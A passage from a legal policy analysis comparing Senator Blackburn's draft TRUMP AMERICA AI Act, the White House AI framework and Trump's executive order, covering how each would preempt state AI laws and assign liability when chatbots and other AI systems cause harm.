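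Blackburn probably removed the preemption of state laws on catastrophic risk from her plan. The March summary does not mention it, and neither does Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), which goes through the bill's preemption clauses. The summary alone would be weak evidence about a 291-page bill, because it also leaves out ethics training for companies' staff, which was in the outline and is still in the bill. If Blackburn did remove the preemption, she gave up the part of her plan that most directly served the White House's purpose, and her March release does not explain why. Sacks had complained to Hewitt about this kind of state law, saying that California's reporting rules were burdensome and would be worse "multiplied by 50". The bill keeps the outline's separate programme for testing advanced AI at the Department of Energy.

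Several other proposals do not appear in the March summary:

- a rule that American businesses get first priority for advanced AI chips before companies export them to China
- a duty on the largest online platforms to work with competing services, which would have applied to those whose US users equal at least 34% of the population
- a housing fund for veterans and middle-class workers
- annual progress reports from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence
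- a right for individuals to sue companies that train AI on their personal data without consent
- protection from antitrust law for copyright owners who license their works collectively

The last of these turned up in the framework two days later, as something Congress should consider.

### Where the 17 titles came from

Blackburn took much of the draft from bills already before the Senate. Roll Call, Manatt and Latham & Watkins between them trace nine of its titles to earlier bills. A dash in the table marks a title that none of them traces to an earlier text.

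| Title | Subject | Earlier text | Blackburn's heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Duty of care for chatbot developers | — | Children |
| II | Reports on AI-related job losses | Hawley bill, November 2025 | Communities |
| III | Repeal of Section 230 | Graham bill | Children |
| IV | Safeguards for minors on online platforms | Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), May 2025 | Children |
| V | Chatbots and minors | GUARD Act, October 2025 | Children |
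| VI | Energy Department tests of advanced AI | Hawley bill | Communities |
| VII | Product liability for AI systems | AI LEAD Act | Children |
| VIII | Audits for political bias | — | Conservatives |
| IX | Standards centre and research partnerships | Overlaps with the Future of AI Innovation Act | Innovation |
| X | Shared computing and data for researchers | Existing National Science Foundation pilot | Innovation |
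| XI | Data centres and electricity bills | Ratepayer Protection Pledge, March 2026 | Communities |
| XII | Digital replicas of voices and likenesses | NO FAKES Act, April 2025 | Creators |
| XIII | Subpoenas for AI training records | TRAIN Act, July 2025 | Creators |
| XIV | Labelling of AI-generated content | Cantwell bill | Creators |
| XV | AI training and fair use | — | Creators |
| XVI | Political neutrality in federal AI purchases | Trump's order of July 2025 | Conservatives |
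| XVII | Savings clause and start date | — | None |

Manatt found that Titles V, XII and XIII reproduce the earlier bills almost word for word, while Title IV includes KOSA's key elements. The match for Title IX is looser, as the Foundation for American Innovation says only that the Future of AI Innovation Act, by Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would also write the standards centre into law.

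Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who often attacks technology companies, sponsored or co-sponsored the bills behind four of the titles. Democrats sponsored the bills behind four titles: Richard Durbin (Title VII, with Hawley as co-sponsor), Chris Coons (XII), Peter Welch (XIII) and Cantwell (XIV). Their sponsorship gives Blackburn a way to ask for Democratic votes. The Senate passed KOSA together with a children's privacy bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not pass the package. Duball expects KOSA's inclusion in the draft to test Democrats such as Richard Blumenthal, the bill's co-sponsor, who would have to explain why they were passing up a chance to enact it.

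A bill that was popular earlier may still need work on its text. Roll Call reported that, in the current Congress, most of these bills had not yet had a markup, the committee session in which members amend a bill and vote on it. Their sponsors had also written them to stand alone, which is evident in the text.

Suppose a companion chatbot encourages a 17-year-old to self-harm. Title V treats anyone under 18 as a minor and sets fines of up to $100,000 per offence. Even if the service also counts as an online platform, Title IV's safeguards would not cover this user, because they protect only users under 17. The Federal Trade Commission could act under Title I, which protects users of any age. Under Title VII, the victim, a state attorney general or the US attorney general could sue.

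Start dates vary too. Companies would have two years, instead of the usual 180 days, to start letting users of AI content tools attach a record of where the content came from, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Senator released draft of TRUMP AMERICA AI Act including design requirement*.

Critics have objected to this patchwork. Omaar (2026), in *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point*, calls the draft a "mood board" for old grievances against large technology companies, and the Cato Institute calls it a "kitchen sink". Both prefer light regulation and would object to many of the provisions on their own. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which worries more about AI's harms, told Duball that, by covering so much at once, the draft "fails to meaningfully address AI's problems".

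A committee could easily fix the mismatched ages and dates, but the provisions on model testing are harder to reconcile because they reflect opposite policies. Title IX would give a legal basis to the standards centre, which works with developers voluntarily. Title VI would bar developers from releasing an advanced system until they had complied with the Energy Department's programme. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that the draft doesn't explain why the government needs both, and that the Energy Department would have 90 days and no new money to set up its programme.

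The variation in preemption is the most awkward for a bill that promises "one federal rulebook". Titles IV and V let states give people more protection than federal law does. Title XII would displace state rules on digital replicas, except for some older laws and those on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. The savings clause in section 1701 protects "generally applicable" law across the whole Act. Blackburn copied the NO FAKES and GUARD bills, which both predate Trump's order, almost unchanged, so a company would have to check each title to find out whether a state AI law would survive.

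## Which state AI laws each document would override

The White House framework would override many more state AI laws than Blackburn's draft would. In the framework, the White House asks Congress to displace burdensome state AI laws in general, with listed exceptions. Blackburn's draft would leave state laws in force unless a particular title displaces them. Trump's order matters here only because it limits what the White House may ask Congress to override, and the framework may go beyond that limit on child safety.

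### The framework's test

In the last chapter of the framework, the White House recommends that Congress "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" and set a "minimally burdensome national standard". It adds that states should not regulate AI development, "unduly burden" people's use of AI "for activity that would be lawful if performed without AI", or penalise developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully.

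The White House does not explain what makes a burden "undue", whose burden counts, or whether a law's benefits can justify it. A reporting duty that is trivial for a large developer could take up much of a start-up's time. Similar wording appeared in a compromise that Blackburn negotiated with Ted Cruz in 2025 and then abandoned, under which some state laws would have survived only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called this an unclear standard that would probably cause extensive litigation. It expected companies to dispute even whether the exemption covered laws against child sexual abuse material.

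The limit on regulating "development" seems clearer. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, takes it to mean laws on how companies create models, as opposed to how people deploy or use them. The White House justifies the limit by calling development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) finds this reasonable but expects arguments over what counts as development. For example, a California law requires high-level summaries of training data, according to Introl's *Federal vs. State AI Law Showdown*. Developers can still train a model however they like, but they have to disclose something about how they did it, so either side could argue over whether the law regulates development.

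The framework's limit on burdening otherwise lawful activity could override the most state laws. A person can lawfully do almost anything that a business does with AI, such as sorting job applications or answering customers. Nearly every state rule on using AI therefore burdens something that would be lawful without AI, and would be overridden only if the burden is "undue". Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether the White House means to override California's requirement that businesses disclose when a customer is talking to a chatbot, or state rules on automated loan decisions. Neither is clear from the framework.

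Michael Kratsios, one of the two advisers responsible for the framework, has suggested a broader meaning than the words support. New York was considering a bill that would make chatbot operators liable if their chatbots practised certain licensed professions, for instance by giving legal advice. According to Kraus, Kratsios suggested in response that the administration would also preempt state laws "banning particular verticals", meaning whole lines of business. But practising law without a licence is already illegal, so the bill does not obviously burden anything that is lawful without AI. The same is true of laws in Nevada and Illinois that extend bans on unlicensed therapy to chatbots. An AI company could reply that a person can get a licence, but neither state lets a chatbot get one.

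Law firms disagree about how much state law the White House framework would displace. Davis Wright Tremaine calls its scope "modest" compared with the administration's earlier positions, whereas Proskauer thinks the White House is asking Congress to preempt a large share of state AI laws. Comparing the framework with the proposed 2025 moratorium partly supports both views. According to R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, the moratorium would have applied to any state law that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would therefore have covered more laws than the framework, but it would have ended after ten years, and the White House mentions no end date for its national standard.

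### What the White House would leave to the states

The largest exception is for "traditional police powers", a state's general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. States could still enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI developers and users, including laws against fraud and laws protecting consumers and children. The exception could preserve many state laws or few, depending on what "general applicability" means.

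The exception for data centres is narrower than the one in the order, because it covers only zoning laws and other powers to "determine the placement of AI infrastructure". A county could still refuse to rezone farmland for a data centre, but a state limit on how much water the data centre may use has little to do with placement. Kraus suggests that the White House might treat such limits as regulation of AI development and therefore open to preemption. States enacted dozens of data-centre laws in 2025. In April 2026 several were considering temporary bans on new construction, and it is unclear whether a statewide ban would count as determining placement.

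The White House wants Congress to ensure that new data centres do not raise households' electricity bills, which could also reduce state authority. As Davis Wright Tremaine notes, state utility commissions normally regulate what households pay, so Congress might have to override some of their powers.

The framework matches the order on a state's own use of AI. States could decide which AI systems to buy and how their police forces and public schools use them. By contrast, Kraus recalls that a near-final draft of the 2025 budget bill would have spared state purchasing rules only if they "streamline" procedures in a way that helps the state adopt AI.

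### The draft's savings clause

The general rule in Blackburn's draft is the savings clause for "generally applicable law" in section 1701. Its examples include common law and "a scheme of sectoral governance", as quoted by Barnes & Thornburg, which presumably means the rules for a particular industry, such as insurance. The December outline from Blackburn's office already had the clause in nearly the same words.

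Some titles also have their own preemption clauses. Title IV, the Kids Online Safety Act, would override conflicting state laws but let states pass laws that provide "greater protection to minors" (quoted in The Daily Signal). Title V, on chatbots and minors, also lets states pass stricter laws, so both titles set a floor. Ariel Fox Johnson, a digital policy consultant, did not expect Title IV to do so. She suggested to Duball that lawmakers may understand how difficult a federal ceiling would be on a subject where states have been active and Congress has not. Title XII, on digital replicas, is closer to a ceiling and would displace most new state claims.

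The law firms that have analysed the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft describe no general clause overriding state AI laws. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) treats the draft as a sign that Congress may choose narrower provisions for each issue instead of "a single blunt preemption clause".

Without a general preemption clause, most state AI laws would survive whether or not section 1701 covers them. A savings clause protects certain laws from preemption, but anyone challenging a law it doesn't cover still has to show that federal law preempts that law.

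A state law that requires employers to hire an auditor to check their recruitment software for racial bias should survive the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft, even if a judge decides that the law is not "generally applicable". No title of the draft appears to override such laws expressly. Title VIII would require audits for political bias, but a company can commission both audits, so the two laws do not conflict. A court would also struggle to conclude that Congress had left states no room to regulate AI, because several titles expressly leave them room.

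The draft's protection of generally applicable laws seems a weak basis for a company to argue that Congress implicitly overrode state laws aimed at AI. Courts usually want clearer evidence before they displace state law on a subject that states have long regulated, and the draft has explicit preemption clauses where Blackburn wanted them. A company might do better by arguing that a particular state law obstructs Congress's goals. Section 1701 would matter most there, because it would protect ordinary negligence or fraud law from that argument but not an AI-specific statute.

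The wording would matter much more in a bill with a general preemption clause. For example, eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) describes a House discussion draft from June that would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but exempt generally applicable ones. Under a statute like that, or one based on the White House framework, a state law's survival could depend on whether a court considers it generally applicable.

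Sen. Marsha Blackburn's draft has no such clause and would mostly add federal duties to the state ones. Barnes & Thornburg advises clients not to assume that they can retire their state compliance programmes. Blackburn's supporters nevertheless describe the draft as if it had the clause. In an endorsement published by her office, Mike Davis wrote that it puts into action Trump's policy to "end the 50-state patchwork".

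### What counts as a generally applicable law

Courts have punished lawyers for filing briefs with material that an AI system made up, and the Cato Institute points out that this took no new AI law. The courts applied existing standards of professional conduct, which cover false citations whether a person or a machine invented them.

The dispute is about statutes written specifically for AI. Brenda Leong, who leads the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, told Duball that section 1701 "broadly preserves all 'generally applicable' state and local AI laws". She expected state requirements for bias audits, transparency and automated decisions to survive, and advised companies in Colorado, Illinois and New York to plan accordingly.

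Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, uses a narrower definition. He thinks the most anyone can say with confidence is that a "generally applicable" law does not single out AI. By that definition, California's SB 53, which regulates the developers of the most advanced models, would probably not qualify, because it imposes duties specifically on AI companies.

Bullock also finds cases that his definition does not settle. Legislators may write a law that clearly responds to AI but never mentions it. An older law, written without AI in mind, may burden AI more than other technologies. Researchers at his organisation, the Institute for Law & AI, looked for relevant court decisions and found none that clarified AI preemption much. If Congress uses the phrase, he expects extensive litigation in which courts reach different answers.

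The summary by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office gives Leong's reading some support. It describes section 1701 as protecting any generally applicable law "that may address artificial intelligence", which suggests that a law can address AI and still be generally applicable. A rule on hiring software might qualify because it applies to every employer in every industry, even though it covers only one way of choosing staff.

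But "generally applicable" must exclude some laws, because Blackburn could have written "any state law" if she had wanted to protect every state AI law. The most obvious laws to exclude are those aimed at AI, so Bullock's definition seems the better reading. Leong is probably still right that bias-audit and transparency laws would survive the draft. Little in the draft displaces them, however a court interprets section 1701.

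In the framework, the White House proposes to preempt unduly burdensome state AI laws and preserve laws of general applicability. If the narrower definition applies, no law written specifically for AI is generally applicable, so the exception for police powers would protect none of the states' AI statutes. States would keep their fraud, negligence and discrimination laws but would have to defend each AI statute by arguing that its burden is not undue.

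### AI laws that protect children

Both the order and the framework make an exception for laws protecting children, but the wording differs. The order's exemption is for "State AI laws" on child safety, so it covers laws written specifically about AI. In the framework, the White House recommends that Congress let states enforce "their own generally applicable laws protecting children", such as a ban on child sexual abuse material, "even where such material is generated by AI". Such a ban covers photographs as well as AI images, unlike a law requiring chatbots to have safeguards for minors, which covers only AI.

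The White House gives a third version in the preemption chapter, which would preserve "laws of general applicability", including "particular laws to protect children". Some lawyers read this broadly. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* lists child safety laws among those that Congress would not preempt, without limiting them to laws of general applicability. Davis Wright Tremaine also thinks the White House regards child protection as a proper subject for state AI regulation.

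Kraus says the provision could also be read to let states keep general laws that happen to cover AI, while laws about AI and children could be preempted. The Daily Signal reports that child-safety experts also fear that any state law referring to data, AI or algorithmic systems might not count as generally applicable, because it applies to a specific technology.

The narrower reading fits the framework's wording better. A law "included" among laws of general applicability should itself be generally applicable, and the White House referred to general applicability in both chapters when it could have repeated Trump's phrase. The best argument for the broader reading is that Trump had forbidden his advisers to propose anything else. If they followed his instructions, "particular laws to protect children" must include AI laws. But the order does not bind Congress, and a congressional committee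 that copied the framework's wording into a bill could unintentionally adopt the narrower exemption.

The framework seems to remove the guaranteed protection that the order gave AI-specific child-safety laws, although Congress would override such a law only if it also failed the framework's main test. A chatbot company would argue that a person may lawfully chat with a teenager, so the state is burdening AI alone. The state could answer that the burden is not undue, since the White House wants AI services to reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation. If Congress wrote its own rules on those risks, a company could call any stricter state rule an undue burden, and the federal rules would become the strictest that states could impose.

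The administration's treatment of state bills leaves unclear which laws would be overridden. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that the administration focused on blocking safety requirements like California's and let states go ahead with child-protection rules for companion chatbots. Tennessee legislators gutted a bill on frontier models after the White House intervened. In February, however, according to Lennett, the administration wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate to oppose a bill that would have required AI developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection.

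These cases suggest that the White House objects mainly to duties on model developers, even duties that protect children, and is more tolerant of rules for particular products. The Justice Department's filing against Minnesota's nudification ban doesn't fit this pattern, because the ban is a rule for a particular product. States also could not rely on the administration's tolerance, because a court would interpret a federal statute by its wording.

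Titles IV and V of Blackburn's draft would allow state laws that protect minors more than the federal rules do, even if those laws are specific to AI.

### Four state laws under the three documents

The table applies the three documents to four state laws. The column for the executive order covers only what the White House may ask Congress to override. Federal lawyers could still challenge any of the four laws in court.

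| State law | Does the order let the White House propose overriding it? | Under the framework | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Yes | Uncertain; notice and review duties at risk | Survives |
| California's SB 53 on frontier developers | Yes | Safety plans probably fall; incident reports uncertain | Probably survives |
| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots and minors | No, where it protects children | Uncertain | Probably survives |
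| Tennessee's ELVIS Act on voice and likeness | Uncertain | Uncertain | Survives, but most similar new laws would not |

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law on 14 May. It will apply from 1 January 2027, though *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

Colorado's replacement law, SB 189, removes the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with compulsory risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). The law now mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and give them a way to object.

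A landlord who uses software to screen tenants must tell applicants in advance, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the software leads to a rejection, the landlord must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. The applicant can correct inaccurate personal data and, as far as is commercially reasonable, ask for reconsideration by a person with the authority to overrule the software. The software's developer must give the landlord information about known risks, intended uses and the kinds of data used in training.

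The Colorado law imposes none of these duties on a landlord who reads every application personally. The law therefore burdens the use of AI for something that is lawful without AI, and its survival under the framework would depend on whether that burden is undue. Colorado could point to the requirements it has already removed, including the impact assessments and risk programmes that Kraus, writing before the change, identified as likely targets. The duty to describe training data is more vulnerable, because a court might treat it as regulation of AI development. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law should survive as a law of general applicability.

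Colorado could also argue that its new law is not an AI law. It applies to "automated decision-making technology", and Marmor and colleagues note that even a program that only checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range would qualify. But Congress could easily write a definition that covers such programs, like the one in the 2025 moratorium, which included automated decision systems.

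The Colorado law would survive under Blackburn's draft. No title of the draft sets rules for telling people about automated decisions on jobs, loans or housing, and a company could send Colorado's notices while undergoing the political-bias audits in Title VIII. Leong predicted in March that such rules would remain in force. She was considering the older, stricter Colorado law, but her conclusion should also apply to the newer, lighter one.

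California's SB 53 is the kind of law the White House seems most eager to override. It requires large AI companies to publish and follow a plan for managing the risks of their most advanced models. These plans cover matters such as cybersecurity and built-in safeguards, which are part of developing a model. Kraus therefore thinks the plans are a likelier target than the law's other main duty, reporting critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Incident reporting looks more like a rule on deployment, though an incident can also happen while a company is still testing a model.

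The White House would put little in SB 53's place. It asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies can understand the most capable models, partly by consulting the models' developers, but it does not recommend that developers publish anything. If Congress followed this advice, the public would lose a source of information about how companies manage catastrophic risks.

California's SB 53 would probably survive the March draft. Section 1701 is unlikely to protect it, but Blackburn appears to have dropped the December outline's preemption of laws like it. A developer could still argue that Title VI, which makes Energy Department testing a condition of releasing an advanced system, shows that Congress has taken over the whole subject of catastrophic AI risk, much as it has taken over nuclear safety. But a developer can publish a plan in California and also submit its system for federal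 testing, and the summary by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office gives no sign that Title VI would exclude the states.

California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, to have safety precautions for minors, according to Introl. The order would stop the White House from proposing to override the law's protections for children, but not any duties it imposes to protect adults. Under the framework, SB 243 would survive only if Congress adopted the generous reading of the child-safety exception or accepted that the law's burden was reasonable.

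Blackburn's draft goes further than California's SB 243 on companion chatbots. According to Barnes & Thornburg, Title V would ban minors from AI companions and require chatbot services to verify every user's age. SB 243 could still help teenagers who got past the age check, and it might cover some chatbots that fall outside the federal definition of a companion. The two laws need not conflict, because a company can keep minors out and also build in California's precautions. If a state allowed minors to use companions with a parent's consent, that permission would have no effect, because companies would still have to obey the federal ban.

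Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect musicians from people who use copies of their voices commercially without permission. Bullock uses it to show how uncertain the meaning of "generally applicable" is. The Act prohibits reproducing an artist's voice by any technological means and does not single out AI, but legislators plainly passed it because AI had made convincing imitations possible. A judge who looked only at the wording would probably call the Act generally applicable, but one who looked at its purpose might not.

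In its AI framework, the White House suggests that Congress consider a federal framework against unauthorised digital replicas, but it does not recommend overriding existing state laws on them. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks preemption may be implicit in the idea of a national framework.

The draft is more precise about digital replicas. Baker Botts' *Federal Lawmakers Reintroduce NO FAKES Act to Combat Unauthorized Digital Replica* explains that the 2025 NO FAKES Act, the basis of the draft's Title XII, would generally preempt related state laws but spare any right to sue that existed under state law on 2 January 2025. The ELVIS Act predates that cut-off. Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, gives it as an example of a law that would survive under the bill's 2026 version, which has the same cut-off date. The Senate Judiciary Committee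 approved that version unanimously on 18 June.

Tennessee, Blackburn's home state, would therefore keep its law, while a state that copied it in 2027 probably could not apply it to digital replicas. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, lists "preempting future state laws" among the bill's purposes. The cut-off could also limit changes to Tennessee's law. If legislators added a new right to sue, it might be preempted because it did not exist on 2 January 2025.

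Title XII is also hard to reconcile with section 1701. If a state passed a law in 2027 against imitating a singer's voice in advertisements by any means, including a human impersonator, Title XII would stop the singer from using that law against a digital replica. But under section 1701 nothing in the Act preempts a generally applicable law, and this one would cover human impersonators as well as AI. Courts usually follow the more specific provision, which would favour Title XII. Blackburn could avoid the dispute by stating in the bill which provision prevails.

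## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

When an AI system hurts someone in the United States, state law usually determines whether a company has to pay. Trump's order doesn't change this, as it contains no rule on liability, only a request for a legislative recommendation. Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would let victims sue AI companies under federal law as well, and would repeal Section 230, the liability shield for online services. The White House wants Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" and to stop states from penalising developers when someone else breaks the law with their models.

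### A duty of care for chatbot developers

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, for example. Under Title I of the bill text from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, every AI chatbot developer would owe one to its chatbot's users. The duty would apply to a harm if a reasonable person would agree that the developer could have foreseen it and that how the developer built or ran the chatbot contributed to it.

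The summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office describes a duty on "AI developers", but the bill text covers only chatbots, meaning programs that accept open-ended questions and compose their own answers. It probably would not cover a shop's automated assistant that can only discuss deliveries, or a model that sorts job applications.

Title I does not specify which harms count, whereas the draft's separate duty on platforms used by minors lists the harms it covers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects in *AI and Kids Safety Need Separate Solutions Not New Problems* (2026) that the "vague language and broad scope" would leave developers exposed to lawsuits they cannot predict. The FTC would clarify the duty by writing rules on minimum safeguards. But Title I sets no deadline for those rules, and the duty would take effect 180 days after enactment,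 possibly before developers know what the minimum is.

Title I does not give injured users a right to sue. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it, and users would receive money only if one of them won it on the users' behalf. A company that knowingly breaks an FTC rule can also owe the government more than $50,000 per violation.

### The four claims in the AI LEAD Act

Title VII of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft would treat an AI system as a product, like a car or a ladder, and let victims themselves sue the developer on any of four claims. Blackburn took the title almost word for word from the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. Fox Rothschild's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) lists Title VII first among the bill's "eye openers".

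| Claim | What the victim must prove | Does the developer's care matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The developer did not take reasonable care over the design, and a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Yes |
| Failure to warn | The developer did not take reasonable care to warn about a risk that it knew of or should have foreseen | Yes |
| Breach of express warranty | The developer made a promise or factual statement about the system, and the system did not live up to it | No |
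| Unreasonably dangerous product | The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it | No |

For each claim, the victim must also prove that the failure or defect was a "proximate cause" of the harm, meaning that the connection is close enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. The standard of proof is the usual civil one, more likely true than not.

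"Design" here includes the choice of training data, fine-tuning, and even "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the finished system. A developer therefore could not defend itself by pointing out that nobody programmed a chatbot to give a particular answer. The victim would still have to show that the risk was foreseeable and that the developer could reasonably have reduced it, perhaps with a filter that other companies already use. If the design was "manifestly unreasonable", the victim would not need to identify an alternative design. A court could also infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. This would help victims because outsiders can rarely identify what went wrong inside a model.

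In a failure-to-warn case, the developer would have a defence if the danger was obvious to an ordinary user. Courts would presume that a danger is not obvious to anyone under 18.

Most of this repeats existing product liability law. The design claim follows a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and scholars. The claim for unreasonably dangerous products follows the institute's 1965 version, which makes sellers strictly liable, so they must pay even if they took "all possible care". States differ over which approach to use for defective designs, and Durbin and Hawley included both. A victim who cannot identify a safer design might therefore bring the strict liability claim, which does not clearly require one.

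The strict liability claim is the hardest to apply to AI. Title VII doesn't define a "defective condition", so a court would have to decide whether one dangerous answer among millions makes a chatbot defective. The defect must also have existed "at the time of sale or distribution". That moment is clear for a ladder, but many developers keep changing their chatbots while people use them.

Title I could make these cases easier to win. Under Title VII, a product that violates an applicable safety regulation counts as defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses. If the FTC's minimum safeguards qualify as a safety regulation, a user harmed by a chatbot that lacked them would no longer have to prove the defect separately. Complying with the safeguards would help a developer in court but would not guarantee a win.

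The list of harms goes beyond death, physical injury and damage to property. It also covers:

- financial and reputational injury
- mental anguish and emotional distress
- "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person"
- losses that follow from someone else's injury, such as the loss of a spouse's companionship

Title VII adds a lot to ordinary product liability law by covering financial injury. Ordinarily, people usually cannot recover money they lost unless the product also hurt someone or damaged other property. Under Title VII, someone who lost their savings by following an AI system's advice could sue for that loss alone, although they would still have to prove one of the four claims. Businesses might not be able to sue. The section headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the enforcement part gives the right to sue only to individuals,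 groups of individuals and government lawyers.

Some of Blackburn's changes narrow the original bill, the AI LEAD Act. That bill would have applied to lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm came earlier, which raised "due process and fairness concerns" according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. Her version omits that clause. Courts normally presume that a new law does not create liability for past conduct, so families who have already lost someone would probably have to rely on state law. She also omitted a clause that let states adopt stronger protections. But the remaining text displaces state law only where it conflicts with Title VII, and the draft's savings clause protects common law, so victims could still bring state negligence claims alongside federal ones.

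### When the company using the AI pays

Title VII distinguishes the developer, which builds an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. The developer would normally pay. A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it made a "substantial modification" to the system, or if it caused the harm by intentionally misusing it.

A modification is substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and it changes what the system is for or how it works. If a clinic adapts a model using tools the developer sells for that purpose, the change would usually not be substantial, so the developer would remain responsible. A use the developer intended can't count as misuse. If the developer never specified a use, a court would infer one from how the developer marketed and distributed the system. Developers would have a reason to specify narrow uses, because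 more of what their customers do would then fall outside those uses.

A deployer that had neither modified nor misused the system could have the case against it dismissed if the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or out of the court's reach, the deployer could have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. It could then try to recover the money from the developer, though probably without much success. This would be a serious risk for a small company that builds its product on a free model from abroad. Title VII would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, which would make them easier to sue but would not ensure that they could pay.

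The rule for cases where both the developer and the deployer are at fault is confusing. Each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability ordinarily lets a victim collect the full amount from either defendant. Suppose a court awards $1 million and finds the developer 70% responsible and the deployer 30%. If the deployer has no money, the victim could ordinarily collect the full $1 million from the developer. But the words "for the portion" seem to limit what the developer owes to $700,000. Barnes & Thornburg describes the provision as joint and several liability, without discussing those words.

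Developers' contracts with deployers and the terms that users accept could not waive a right, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability under Title VII or state law. This would probably bar terms that make users give up class actions or take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Two businesses could presumably still agree to a reasonable cap on damages.

### What the repeal of Section 230 would change

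Title III would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posted. If a user defames a neighbour on a social network, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not the network. The section also protects services that remove posts in good faith.

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 after a New York court ruled, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), that an online service was responsible for users' posts partly because it moderated its message boards. An earlier ruling had found a service that did not review posts not liable. Services therefore had a reason not to moderate, and repeal could bring that incentive back. Blackburn does not propose a narrower protection to replace Section 230. The two-year delay, which Manatt calls a "transition period", would give Congress time to write one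 but not require it to.

Repeal would deprive services of a way to end most cases like the neighbour's before spending much on lawyers. It would not by itself make a service liable for anything. The neighbour would still need to prove defamation, and the First Amendment would still protect much of what services publish.

The effect on chatbots is less certain. Section 230 covers information provided by someone else, but a chatbot composes its own answers. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision as members of Congress, have said it does not cover generative AI. If they are right, Title III would matter mainly for social networks and other services that host users' material, including what users make with AI.

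### The White House's two statements on liability

The White House AI framework offers no liability rules. Its chapter on children warns Congress against vague rules on what content is allowed and "open-ended liability", either of which could lead to excessive litigation. Its chapter on preemption says states should not be able to penalise AI developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

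The White House probably objects to open-ended liability for harm to adults as well as children. The first statement appears among recommendations about children, so it may apply only to child-safety laws, but the concern about excessive litigation makes as much sense for adults. Title I of Blackburn's draft seems to create such liability, because developers would have a duty to prevent harms that the text does not list. Title VII is more specific about what a victim must prove, but its strict liability claim could also be called open-ended because it is based on an undefined defect.

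The statement about third parties resembles Section 230, because both protect a company from paying for what somebody else did. In *A New Section 230* (2025), Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, had already described the push for preemption as "version 2.0" of that provision and said it would give technology companies broad immunity. The White House's proposal is narrower than the immunity Carson feared. It would not protect a developer whose product is dangerous in ordinary, lawful use, and it limits only what states may do, so Congress could still make developers liable under federal law.

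The meaning of "penalize" is also unclear. A fine is a penalty, but a court order to compensate a victim is not usually called one. If the word covers only fines and criminal punishment, private lawsuits under state law could continue. If it also covers damages, victims would lose claims that many states now allow when a company carelessly makes a crime easier to commit.

### A modified chatbot that encourages self-harm

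Suppose a company licenses a general-purpose model and turns it into a companion app. The company removes the instructions that make the model refer suicidal users to a crisis line, and trains it to agree with whatever users say. The app encourages a 30-year-old man to harm himself, and he is seriously injured.

The order does not change his legal position. He could sue the app company, the model's developer or both under state law, probably for negligence and for selling a defective product. He would have to show that they owed him a duty, that they failed to take reasonable care or sold a defective product, and that this caused his injury. Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because courts have often treated a person's decision to harm himself, rather than anyone else's carelessness, as the legal cause of the injury.

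He could also sue under Title VII of Blackburn's draft. His claim against the app company would depend on whether it had made a substantial modification. If the developer's contract forbade removing the safety instructions and the developer had no reason to expect their removal, the app company would be liable as a developer. He could then argue that keeping the crisis-line instructions was a reasonable alternative design, which should be easy to show because the original model had them.

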